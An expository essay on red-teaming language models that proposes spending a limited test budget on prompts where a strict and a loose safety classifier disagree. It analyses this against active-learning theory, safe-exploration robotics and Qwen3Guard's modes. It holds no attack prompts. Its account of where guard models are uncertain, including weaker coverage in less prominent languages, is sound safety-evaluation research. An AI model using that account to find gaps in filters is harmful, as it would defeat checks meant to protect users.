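# Directing red-teaming effort to where pessimistic and optimistic safety classifiers disagree

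## The proposal, and three things a test can be for

Red-teaming means testing an AI system with inputs meant to make it behave unsafely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues trace the term to the US military, which by the 1960s used "red teams" to model how the Soviet Union might act. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". With a language model, the tester writes a prompt, sends it to the model under test (the target model) and checks whether the response is one the developer would want to prevent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a key advantage of red-teaming over fixed benchmarks is that red teams can design inputs for the specific system they are testing.

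Software now does much of this work. In the set-up described in *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes the attacks, the target model answers them, and a classifier scores each answer for harm. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading models, lists 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. That is still a tiny sample of what people could type into a chat window, and a team testing one model before release can run far fewer tests. *RedTopic* (2025) names query limits, time and restrictions on access as the usual constraints. The need for experts to judge the responses is a further constraint. The test budget is the number of tests whose outcomes the team can obtain and judge.

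In each test, a judge labels the model's response safe or unsafe, and an unsafe label counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model following written instructions. The same prompt can get different labels for two reasons. First, language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can fail once and pass the next time. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) put 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. With five responses per prompt, 771 prompts produced at least one failure; with 150 responses per prompt, 1,554 did. Second, judges can disagree about the same response. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges on identical responses from two models, and the share of attacks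 counted as successful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge.

### The rule

Guard models are classifiers that mark prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Companies mostly use them as filters around a chat model, but they can also help to plan tests, because classifying a million prompts with a small guard model costs much less than having a million responses judged. The proposal uses two guard models. The pessimistic one calls an input unsafe unless the evidence shows it is safe, and the optimistic one calls it safe unless the evidence shows otherwise.

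The rule is to run both classifiers over the pool of candidate prompts and use the test budget on the disagreement region, which is the set of prompts that the pessimistic classifier labels unsafe and the optimistic classifier labels safe. The rule excludes the prompts that both label safe, called the agreed-safe region, and the prompts that both label unsafe.

One such pair is already available to download. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model group, released Qwen3Guard, a guard model that labels prompts safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts a controversial prompt as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The two modes therefore disagree on exactly the controversial prompts in a pool.

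The idea is an old one in active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose which examples to label. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes an algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner that tracks the version space, meaning all classifiers of a given kind that are consistent with the labels seen so far. The algorithm requests a label for an input only if at least two classifiers in the version space disagree on it; otherwise it infers the label. The red-teaming rule uses two classifiers instead of the whole version space.

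Wan and colleagues' comparison of judges is a hint that disagreement is a productive place to look. All eight judges rejected 918 of 1,040 responses as failed attacks and all eight accepted 10 as successes, which left 112 on which they split. A human annotator had found 48 successful attacks in the whole set, and 39 of them were among those 112. This is only a hint because the judges read responses, which don't exist until the team has run the test, while the rule has to work from prompts.

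### Harmful text and failing models

A guard model that reads a prompt estimates whether the text is harmful or asks for something harmful. A red team needs to know whether the target model will give a harmful answer. The two can easily differ, because models respond differently to the same prompts. On the same 5,694 prompts, Broadwater and Broadwater found 7.5% of responses unsafe for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.63% for Gemma 3n E4B, a twelvefold difference. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, report a wider gap on 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks: the leading open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time, and the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. They recommend scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model gave back.

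A classifier that sees only the prompt returns the same verdict whichever model is under test. A red team guided by two such classifiers would therefore target the same disagreement region for the model that fails 44% of the time and for the one that almost never does. Qwen's "controversial" label covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Classifiers' disagreements over such content are also often about policy, and no number of tests on the target model will resolve them.

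Unlike a harm classifier, a predictor of failure has to be trained on the target model's own responses. Broadwater and Broadwater built one by collecting five responses to each prompt, labelling them, and training a classifier to predict from features of the prompt how likely the target was to fail. They then used it to rank prompts that had not yet failed. Such a predictor requires an initial round of tests before it can save any, and there is no reason to expect one trained on Qwen to rank prompts well for Gemma. But running a prompt on which two such predictors disagree gives direct evidence about which is right, while running one on which two harm classifiers disagree does so only if the borderline texts also happen to be the ones that the target model handles badly.

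### An invented example

Suppose a team has a pool of 1,000,000 prompts, a budget of 3,000 tests, and two classifiers that predict whether the target model will fail. Assume that each prompt either makes the model fail or does not, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The numbers below are made up but follow a plausible pattern, with a huge region that is almost entirely safe, a small one that is almost entirely unsafe, and a contested region in between.

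| Where the 3,000 tests go | Prompts available | Share that fail | Failures present | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers say safe | 920,000 | 0.1% | 920 | 3 |
| The classifiers disagree | 60,000 | 20% | 12,000 | 600 |
| Both classifiers say unsafe | 20,000 | 90% | 18,000 | 2,700 |
| Anywhere, at random | 1,000,000 | 3.1% | 30,920 | about 93 |

The expected number of failures found is the number of tests multiplied by the share that fail. If the aim is to collect failures, the disagreement region is the wrong place to test. Following the rule finds about six and a half times as many failures as testing at random, but testing only the prompts that both classifiers call unsafe finds four and a half times as many as the rule does.

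### What the tests are for

Whether 600 finds is a good result depends on why the team is testing. Feffer and colleagues found in their survey that the purpose of red-teaming exercises is often vague. A test can have at least three purposes: learning where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies, finding as many failures as possible, and estimating how often the model fails.

Other fields keep these purposes apart. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, cover cars, aircraft and similar machines, and treat finding any input that breaks the system and estimating its failure probability as separate tasks. The separation also affects how tests are chosen. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that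 detects runways, using three formulas to select tests within a single budget. The first picks conditions where their statistical model of the system is most uncertain. The second picks conditions where the predicted chance of failure is close to one half, to sharpen the boundary between failure and success. The third samples conditions where the model predicts failure and which an aircraft is likely to meet. The disagreement rule resembles the first two formulas but has no counterpart to the third.

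**Finding failures.** *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) calls this goal active search and shows that, with one test left, the best choice is the input most likely to fail. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) calls this strategy "most-likely positive" and notes that active search favours different selection strategies from active learning.

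When more than one test remains, the prompt most likely to fail is not always the best one to test next. Garnett and colleagues give a small case that is easy to put numbers on. One prompt has a 50% chance of failing, and two others are certain to share an outcome, with a 40% chance that both fail. The team can run two tests. Starting with the 50% prompt gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 expected finds. Starting with one of the linked pair gives 1.1, because if it fails, the other will too, and if it passes, the team can still test the 50% prompt. So a team that only wants finds can have good reason to test uncertain prompts, provided that one result helps predict many others. In the invented example, the team has little reason to do this, because the region that both classifiers call unsafe holds more prompts than the team can test and already yields 2,700 finds out of a possible 3,000.

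A better objection to the figure of 2,700 is that it may count the same failure many times. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) points out that a plain count values every discovery equally, although one more member of a familiar class may be worth less than the first of a new one. Feffer and colleagues describe red-team evaluators on a time limit who kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. A team that wants variety might well prefer 600 contested failures to 2,700 obvious ones, but the contested prompts could be just as repetitive, because disagreement between two classifiers does not measure variety.

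**Estimating the failure rate.** In the invented example, the rule estimates the failure rate poorly. The true rate in the pool is 3.1%. A random sample of 3,000 would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, while the share of failures among 3,000 tests in the disagreement region would be about 20%. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, explain that a plain average over deliberately chosen tests is biased, so they use a weighted average instead. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) divides the budget between groups of inputs to make the estimate as precise as possible, but this differs from the proposed rule in both method and aim.

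Even an unbiased rate can change while the model stays the same, because, as Kaur (2026) stresses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, it also depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule and how the inputs were sampled. For related reasons, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer. A team that follows the disagreement rule and reports that "20% of our tests succeeded" is mostly describing how it selected its prompts.

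**Learning the boundary.** This is the goal the rule suits. Each label from the disagreement region shows which of the two classifiers is right about that prompt, whereas in the agreed regions they are either both right or both wrong. After a few hundred tests in the disagreement region, the team in the example would know that roughly four in five prompts there are safe, and so that the pessimistic classifier makes most of the mistakes. The 2,700 failures from the agreed-unsafe region would mostly confirm what both classifiers had already predicted.

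Entropy measures the uncertainty of an outcome in bits. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 for a certainty and 1 for a fair coin. A test in the disagreement region, where the failure rate is 20%, has an entropy of 0.72 bits. A test where both classifiers say unsafe has 0.47, and one where both say safe has about 0.01. These figures are upper limits on how much can be learned from a label, and the actual amount may be much less. If the 12,000 contested failures are scattered without a pattern among the 60,000 prompts, then 3,000 labels reveal the failure rate in that region but almost nothing about which of the other 57,000 prompts fail. If the failures have something in common, such as a language or a style of disguise, a classifier retrained on the 3,000 labels can sort much of the remainder without further tests. The case for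 the rule depends on failures usually having something in common.

The theorems of active learning address only this goal. They bound label complexity, the number of labels a method needs to reach a given error, but do not guarantee how many failures it will find along the way. Error here means the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, with missed failures and false alarms counted equally. In the invented example, the optimistic classifier is wrong on 14,920 prompts and the pessimistic one on 50,920, so the optimistic classifier has much lower error. But it misses 12,920 of the 30,920 failures, while the pessimistic one misses 920. A red team that cares more about missed failures than false alarms would have to give missed failures more weight in the measure of error before the theorems could apply to its problem.

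## How a pessimistic and an optimistic classifier are built

A team's labelled tests show whether the tested prompts are safe and, given some assumption about which prompts resemble each other, whether similar prompts are too. Where the labels leave the answer open, the pessimistic classifier predicts "unsafe" and the optimistic one predicts "safe". A team can build such a pair in at least three ways: by pushing two neural networks to opposite extremes, changing the mix of training data, or computing confidence bounds. These methods give very different grounds for trusting the classifiers' predictions where they agree.

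### The smallest and the largest safe set

The neural-network method is the oldest. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) describes what is to be learned as a concept, which is a set of inputs, such as all the points inside a rectangle. The learner sees examples labeled as inside the set (positive) or outside it (negative), and a concept is consistent if it matches every label. Usually many concepts are consistent. A most specific consistent concept contains as little as possible beyond the positive examples, and a most general one contains as much as possible without including a negative example.

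Suppose the concept is the set of prompts that the target model handles safely. The most specific consistent concept is then the smallest set of prompts that the team could call safe without contradicting a test. This is the pessimistic classifier, because it calls a prompt unsafe unless the test results rule that out. The most general consistent concept is the largest set that the team could call safe without contradicting a test, which makes it the optimistic classifier. If the team treats failures, rather than safe prompts, as the positive class, the most specific concept becomes the optimistic classifier.

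Suppose a team could place every prompt on a scale from 0 to 100, and knew that the model handles everything below some point safely and fails on everything above it. Prompts at 20 and 35 have passed, and prompts at 70 and 90 have failed. The smallest safe set then runs from 0 to 35, and the largest runs from 0 to just below 70. If a prompt at 50 passed, the smallest set would extend to 50, and if it failed, the largest would shrink to just below 50. Testing a prompt at 10 or 95 would change neither set.

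Cohn and colleagues define the region of uncertainty as the set of inputs on which at least two consistent concepts disagree, which is the disagreement region of the whole version space. Let α be the probability that a random input falls inside it. No consistent concept can have an error above α, because the true concept is also consistent and can differ from the others only inside the region. But α is also the probability that the learner gains any information from a random test. In the example, with prompts spread evenly along the scale, α is 0.35, so about two in three random tests would be wasted. As learning continues, α shrinks and random testing becomes less efficient, while every test inside the region still rules out some consistent concepts. All of this assumes error-free labels and a class of concepts that includes the true one.

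### Two networks pushed to the extremes

Nobody can list all the settings of a neural network that are consistent with its training examples. Even the most specific and most general consistent concepts can be too numerous to keep, since their number may grow exponentially with the number of examples. Cohn and colleagues therefore kept one of each. They ranked concepts by the probability that a random input falls inside them, and tried to train one consistent network with that probability as low as possible and another with it as high as possible.

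The most specific network is trained alternately on real examples and on "background" points, which are extra unlabelled points drawn at random from the input distribution and all labelled negative, whatever their true class. It learns to classify every input as negative except where real positive examples push it towards positive. The most general network is trained the same way, but with every background point labelled positive.

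The hard part is balancing the real and artificial labels. A real example that the network has already learned produces almost no further correction, while a wrongly labelled background point keeps producing corrections throughout training. To stop the background points from dominating, Cohn and colleagues reduced their influence as the network's error on real examples fell. If η is the ordinary learning rate and δ is the squared error on the latest real example, the next background point gets a learning rate of γδη, with γ between 0 and 1. Ideally the background points' influence would be only infinitesimally weaker than that of the real examples, but training would then take far too long, so they settled on γ = 0.75.

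Together, the two networks form an SG-network, short for "specific" and "general". To choose queries, the learner runs both networks on an unlabelled input. If they agree, it discards the input. If they disagree, it obtains the true label and adds the example to both training sets. This is a computationally feasible approximation of CAL, an algorithm named after its inventors' initials that uses the whole version space.

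A red team could use the same recipe with few changes. The background points would be untested prompts from its pool, labelled "unsafe" to train the pessimistic classifier and "safe" to train the optimistic one, and the real examples would be the tests already judged. The method also tolerates bad training fairly well. If one network fails to learn a real example, the two will tend to disagree there, and the area gets more tests. If training leaves the networks less pessimistic and less optimistic than the labels allow, each test still resolves a disagreement between them. But they will then agree on more prompts than the labels justify, which matters a good deal if the team plans not to test the region both classifiers call safe.

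Cohn and colleagues tried the method on three small problems. In one, networks learned to recognise points inside a pair of triangles from up to 150 labels, and those trained on selected points did consistently better than those trained on random ones. In another, networks learned a threshold function of 25 inputs. Error fell almost exponentially with the number of selected labels, but only in inverse proportion to the number of random ones. On the fitted curves, error after 150 labels was about 4% with selected points and 13% with random ones.

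The remaining problem is the closest to red-teaming, because unlabelled inputs took almost no effort to obtain but labelling them was slow. An electrical power system is secure for some combinations of loads and risks overheating and brownouts for others, and checking a combination means solving a set of equations. Cohn and colleagues trained networks on 500 random combinations, then added one round of points on which the specific and general networks disagreed. They measured error on 14,979 random test points.

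| Labels in total | All random | 500 random, the rest selected | Relative reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5.47% | 5.17% | about 5.5% |
| 2,500 | 4.82% | 4.21% | about 12.7% |

Cohn and colleagues put the gain with 800 labels at over 10.7%, which does not match the error rates they report. The gains are modest, but a single round of selection probably understates the method, since error on the 25-input problem fell further when they split the same work into more, smaller rounds. However, the power system had only four inputs. Cohn and colleagues warn that with many inputs, or with a very flexible class of networks, the region of uncertainty can cover nearly everything until the concept is already well learned. Both conditions are extreme here, since prompts are high-dimensional inputs and language models are very flexible networks.

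### Strict and loose guard models

Guard models today are language models fine-tuned on very large sets of examples, and their developers don't look for the most specific classifier consistent with the data. Qwen used a cruder method to get a cautious and a permissive version, changing the proportion of safe and unsafe examples in training.

Qwen had 1.19 million training samples, some with human labels and some synthetic, but very few were labelled "controversial". To find borderline cases, the team split the data into two halves. On one half it trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one strict and the other loose. It then ran both models on the other half and labelled every item they disagreed on as controversial. To label the rest of the data, it swapped the halves and repeated the process with a second strict and loose pair. A larger model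 then helped clean up the labels, and Qwen trained its released guard models on the resulting safe, unsafe and controversial labels.

The data is split because a model tends to repeat the labels it was trained on, so running the two classifiers on their own training data would hide many of the borderline cases. A red team already has this separation, because it is choosing among prompts it has not yet tested.

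Qwen gives two conflicting accounts of which proportion of safe to unsafe training examples makes a model strict. In its preliminary experiments, doubling the share of safe examples made the model more permissive, and some borderline items moved from unsafe to safe. But its description of the pipeline says the strict model was trained with extra safe examples and the loose model with extra unsafe ones. The preliminary result is more plausible, because a classifier trained on more safe examples will usually label more items safe. The later description may have the two models reversed. Anyone who copies the method should check which model flags more held-out prompts.

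The scores below are F1 scores on English prompts for the largest released model, which has 8 billion parameters. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the model flags) on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
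| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |

Which mode classifies better depends on the benchmark. Loose mode scores 14 points higher on ToxicChat and 15 points lower on Aegis, and Qwen attributes this to the benchmarks following different safety policies.

On HarmBench, strict mode makes no mistakes and loose mode scores 98.5, which means it misses about 3% of the harmful prompts. A team that took its candidate prompts from HarmBench would therefore find almost none on which the two modes disagree, however often the target model failed on those prompts.

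The gap between strict and loose mode also varies widely by language. On the multilingual benchmark RTP-LX, the same model scores 92.1 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode on English prompts. Averaged over 30 less prominent languages, the scores are 83.9 and 43.9. The wider gap suggests that the model labels far more of the harmful prompts in those languages controversial. A red team using this pair would therefore shift its tests towards those languages. That could be useful if the target model is also weaker in them, but the guard model's scores don't show whether it is.

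Both halves of an SG-network are trained to fit every real label, so a disagreement between them marks a question that the labels leave open. Qwen's strict and loose models do not have to fit every label. A lopsided training set can push one of them to contradict labels it has seen, so the two may disagree on a question that the data already answered.

A team could use the same method to build predictors of the target model's failures, but it would have too few failures to train on. In the hypothetical case, 3,000 random tests would produce about 93 failures. To raise the unsafe share of the training data, the team would have to repeat those 93 many times or discard most of the tests the model passed.

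### Confidence bounds in safe exploration

"Pessimistic" and "optimistic" have exact meanings in robotics research on safe exploration, where a robot has to learn which actions are safe without taking an unsafe one. A typical example is a Mars rover that can't climb steep slopes and has only rough information about the terrain ahead.

In the usual set-up, a location x is safe if q(x) ≥ 0, where q is an unknown function. The robot takes noisy readings of q and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every location. The standard deviation is small near past readings and grows with distance from them. The robot then computes a lower bound l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and an upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x), with β large enough that q lies between them everywhere with high probability. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*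 (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) defines the pessimistic safe set as the locations where l(x) ≥ 0 and the optimistic safe set as those where u(x) ≥ 0. Locations in the optimistic set but outside the pessimistic one correspond to the red team's disagreement region.

In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) add a limit on how fast safety can change. In their algorithm, GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), q can change by at most L per unit of distance, so the robot can use what it knows about one location to learn about its neighbours. A location x enters the pessimistic set if some location z already in the set has l(z) − L·d(x,z) ≥ 0, where d is the distance between them. The test for the optimistic set is u(z) − L·d(x,z) − ε ≥ 0, where ε is the accuracy beyond which the algorithm stops trying to learn.

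Suppose the bounds on safety at z are 3 and 7, safety can change by at most 1 per metre, and ε is small enough to ignore. If the bounds hold, ground up to 3 metres from z is safe. Ground between 3 and 7 metres away might turn out to be safe once the robot knows more about z. Ground more than 7 metres away can't be certified from z, even if the safety at z turns out to be 7.

GoOSE works alongside another algorithm that pursues the robot's goal without accounting for safety. That algorithm proposes a location from the optimistic set. If the location is also in the pessimistic set, the robot goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE looks for locations inside the pessimistic set that could help extend it towards the proposed location, and takes a reading at the most uncertain of them. It repeats this until the proposed location enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic set. If it drops out,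 the other algorithm has to propose a different location.

Turchetta and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure. Besides the limit L, it requires that q be smooth (have a bounded norm in the function space associated with the Gaussian process), that the noise in the readings be well behaved, and that the robot start from a set of locations known to be safe. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ for a δ the user chooses, the robot never visits an unsafe location and, after a finite number of readings, has certified everything it could safely certify from its starting point, up to accuracy ε. The bound on that number grows with the size of the reachable area and at least quadruples when ε is halved.

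Their experiments did not meet these conditions. They fixed β at 3 because the theorem's value makes exploration slow, and they dropped L because it is hard to estimate in practice. With these changes, GoOSE found its first safe path in simulations on real Martian terrain using 30% of the samples that an earlier algorithm needed. The guarantee therefore applies to a somewhat different version of the method from the one tested.

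Later work has loosened some of the restrictions. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with an estimator whose update time does not depend on how much data the robot has gathered. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for a rover skidding to an unintended location. Both still assume a safe starting set and a limit on how sharply safety can change.

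Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) state in *Transductive Active Learning* that, for safe exploration in general, the true safe set contains the pessimistic set and lies within the optimistic set, with high probability at all times. If that held for prompts, the region both classifiers label safe would almost certainly contain no failures, and a red team could leave it untested with almost no risk of missing one.

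The smoothness assumption probably doesn't hold for prompts. Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* that such assumptions fail even in driving, where a pedestrian's presence changes the degree of safety abruptly. A small change in a prompt's wording can have the same effect. Qwen's training data includes pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording, one asking how to make a bomb and the other how to make a cake. A distance that reflects meaning would put these two far apart, but the team would also have to know how fast the target model's behaviour can change along that distance. Turchetta and colleagues found the equivalent number hard to estimate even for robots.

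Wachi and colleagues drop the smoothness assumption and treat safety as an increasing function of a weighted sum of observed features, so safety can change suddenly. A red team could try this approach with features computed from the prompt, but the guarantee would then depend on those features capturing everything that makes the target model fail.

### A red team can test where a robot can't

The robot's most severe restriction is that it can take readings only inside its pessimistic set and has to infer what lies outside. A rover that tests an unsafe slope may be lost. A failed red-team test, run in isolation, produces a harmful response that a judge reads and labels, so the team can test directly in the disagreement region.

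Hübotter and colleagues' theorems show how much this freedom helps, at least for functions that a Gaussian process describes well. They distinguish the target points, where the function is to be learned, from the points where the learner may sample. After n samples, the remaining variance at a target x is at most η²(x) + C·γ(n)/√n, where η²(x) is the variance that would remain even if the function were fully known at the permitted points, γ(n) is the most information about the targets that n permitted samples can provide, and C is a constant. If the learner may sample the target itself, η²(x) is zero and the bound improves to C′·γ(n)/n, where C′ is another constant. A robot may therefore remain uncertain about some targets however many samples it takes, while a red team could resolve its uncertainty about all of them with enough tests. The red team's bound also falls faster.

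Their experiments also suggest that the disagreement rule does not fully use this freedom. When the function was smooth, the most informative samples often lay outside the target region. Methods that chose each sample for its expected effect on the targets beat a method that sampled wherever uncertainty was highest, even when that method sampled only within the target region. By analogy, testing a prompt that both classifiers label unsafe could sometimes reveal more about the contested prompts than testing one of the contested prompts.

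### Why two cut-offs on one score are not the same

Most guard models can output a probability that a prompt is unsafe, so a team could build both classifiers from a single model, without artificial labels, by setting two cut-offs. The pessimistic classifier would call a prompt safe only if the probability is below 0.1, while the optimistic classifier would call it safe up to 0.9. The team would then test every prompt in between.

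Cohn and colleagues tried the same shortcut with a single network, treating outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as the region of uncertainty. On the triangle problem, its results were much more erratic than those of random sampling or the SG-network. They attribute this to the band measuring one network's uncertainty rather than the disagreement among all the networks that fit the labels. A single network can be very confident where the others would disagree with it. Ordinary training makes this worse because it tends to draw sharp boundaries even through areas without any labels. In one run, the shortcut never went back to a triangle that the initial sample had missed.

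A numerical example with confidence bounds shows the same difference. Two locations both have an estimated safety of 2, but one is close to past readings and has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the other is far from them and has a standard deviation of 3. With β = 2, the bounds at the near location are 1 and 3, so both the pessimistic and optimistic sets include it. The bounds at the far location are −4 and 8, so only the optimistic set includes it. Any pair of fixed cut-offs on the estimate alone would treat the two locations identically.

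Two cut-offs on a single score work when the prompts are already in the correct order and only the position of the boundary is in doubt. This was the case in the 0-to-100 example, where the cut-offs for the smallest and largest safe sets were 35 and just short of 70. A team that sets two cut-offs on a guard model's score is assuming that the model also orders prompts correctly. It will never test a prompt that the model has confidently put at the wrong end of the scale.

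Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, tested how well such scores hold up when the cut-off moves. They graded prompts and responses into five levels of severity and defined strict, moderate and loose standards by where they drew the line between safe and unsafe. For each standard, they tuned a separate cut-off on each guard model's score. Qwen3Guard did best on prompts under the strict standard, and its F1 score fell by 19.2% under the loose one.

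Part of that fall occurs because fewer items count as unsafe under the loose standard. Half of the items in the benchmark are harmless and the rest are spread evenly over the other four levels, so 50% are unsafe under the strict standard and only 25% under the loose one. A classifier that catches 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones under both standards would score 90 on the strict one and about 82 on the loose one. The rest of the fall suggests that the guard model's probability is a poor measure of how severe a prompt is.

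Ding and colleagues' remedy is a guard model trained to output a severity score from 0 to 100, with default cut-offs at 20, 40 and 60, and they report that it holds up better when the standard changes. This helps a platform that wants to adjust how strict its filter is. It is less useful to a red team, because prompts that score between 20 and 60 are mildly or moderately harmful, and the target model may handle them predictably.

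The released version of Qwen3Guard is closer to this shortcut than its training history suggests. The "controversial" labels came from disagreements between separately trained models, but the guard model that a team can download is a single network that gives both the strict and the loose verdict. When it labels a new prompt "controversial", it is predicting that the prompt resembles ones on which the original pairs disagreed. If the network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of prompt, both verdicts will be wrong. A team that wants disagreement between separately trained models would have to train its own pair.

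### What a single pair leaves out

Even when the pessimistic and optimistic classifiers are both well trained, they cover only part of the version space's disagreement region, because there can be several largest safe sets and the optimistic classifier can represent only one.

Suppose prompts vary in how heavily the user disguises the request and in how much technical detail it asks for. The team has run two tests, in which a plain, vague prompt passed and a disguised, detailed one failed. The failure could be due to the disguise, in which case all plain prompts may be safe, or to the detail, in which case all vague prompts may be. If the safe set is a rectangle, as in Cohn and colleagues' example, with one limit on each feature, then the set of all plain prompts and the set of all vague prompts are each as large as a safe set can get while staying consistent with the tests, and neither contains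 the other.

If plain prompts are more common in the pool, the optimistic classifier will learn to treat the disguise as the cause. It then labels disguised, vague prompts unsafe. The pessimistic classifier does too, because it labels nearly everything unsafe at this stage. Since the two classifiers agree, the rule skips these prompts, even though no one has tested the target model on them.

The same thing can happen in the agreed-safe region if there are several smallest safe sets. With flexible classifiers such as neural networks, the smallest safe set also need not lie inside the largest. Cohn and colleagues' networks are the smallest and largest only by probability, so the "pessimistic" network may call some prompts safe that the "optimistic" one calls unsafe. Their query rule includes these prompts, but the red-teaming rule would skip them because it selects only prompts that the optimistic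 network calls safe and the pessimistic one calls unsafe.

Cohn and colleagues knew that they were sampling from only part of the region, so they kept each round small and retrained both networks after it. In the example, a round of tests on plain, detailed prompts would soon show whether the detail causes failures too. If it does, "all plain prompts" can no longer be the optimistic classifier's safe set, and the largest one left is "all vague prompts". The disguised, vague prompts then enter the disagreement region. One large round would have used the whole budget before those prompts entered the region.

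Using more classifiers also helps. Cohn and colleagues cite work by Freund and others showing that committees of more than two members estimate a query's usefulness much better than committees of two. Smaller rounds and larger committees both take more computing time, and on simple problems, making the rounds ever smaller brings less and less benefit. But for a red team, retraining a few small classifiers is likely to cost much less than having experts judge several hundred responses, so a budget of 3,000 tests is better spent in ten rounds of 300 than in a single round.

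## How many labels disagreement sampling saves when labels are reliable

The saving is largest when a single cut-off separates safe prompts from unsafe ones, as on the 0-to-100 scale used earlier. Suppose a team wants a cut-off that misclassifies at most a share ε of prompts. With random tests it needs about 1/ε labels, because a test helps only if it lands near the boundary. Dasgupta describes a method that needs far fewer. The team draws 1/ε prompts without labels, orders them along the scale and tests the middle one. If that prompt fails, the boundary is lower down, so the team next tests the prompt a quarter of the way along; if it passes, the team tests the one three quarters of the way along. Each test halves the range that could contain the boundary, so about log₂(1/ε) labels are enough. For an error of one in a million, the team still has to collect a million prompts, but it has to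 label only about 20 responses instead of a million.

Real prompts don't come in a known order, so a team can't test the middle one. CAL, the algorithm with the best-developed theory, instead picks inputs at random and requests a label only if the input falls inside the disagreement region.

### The CAL algorithm

Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, set out the algorithm in a few lines, which amount to the following:

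1. Let V be the set of all classifiers under consideration, and fix a budget of n labels.
2. Draw the next unlabelled input at random.
3. If at least two classifiers in V disagree on it, obtain its label and remove from V every classifier that gets it wrong.
4. If all the classifiers in V agree on it, leave V unchanged and do not obtain the label.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. Return any classifier still in V.

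Step 4 saves labels, and it relies on the true rule being in V. If every classifier in V classifies a prompt as safe, the true rule does too, so the prompt is safe. Requesting the label would not change V, because every classifier in V already predicts it correctly. After m inputs, CAL therefore has the same V as random labelling, which labels all m, and the two methods differ only in how many labels they request.

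Disagreement sampling needs very few labels to locate a single cut-off. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky analysed this case as a guessing game in which the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere. Their formulas imply that a label at a random point in the gap where the cut-off could still lie typically shrinks that gap by a factor of about 1.65, compared with 2 for a label at the midpoint. Shrinking the gap a millionfold therefore takes CAL about 28 labels, only eight more than binary search.

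V is usually far too large to store, but Dasgupta gives a method that doesn't require storing it. To decide whether to test a prompt, the method adds it to the labelled examples as "safe" and looks for a classifier that fits them all, then does the same with the prompt marked "unsafe". If both searches succeed, the prompt is in the disagreement region. If only one succeeds, the label used in that search must be correct.

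### The disagreement coefficient

CAL saves labels only if the disagreement region shrinks quickly as the classifiers in V improve. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, measures this with the disagreement coefficient, θ. Its definition uses three other quantities:

- The distance between two classifiers h and h′ is P[h(X) ≠ h′(X)], the probability that they disagree on a random input X.
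- The ball B(h\*, r) contains every classifier in the class whose distance from the true rule h\* is at most r.
- DIS(V) is the disagreement region of V.

The coefficient is then

θ = sup over r > 0 of P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) / r,

where "sup" means the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. Each classifier in the ball is wrong on at most a share r of inputs, but different classifiers may be wrong on different inputs. If they all make their mistakes in the same few places, the disagreement region is small and so is θ. If the mistakes are scattered, the region can cover a large share of all inputs even though every classifier in the ball is nearly right.

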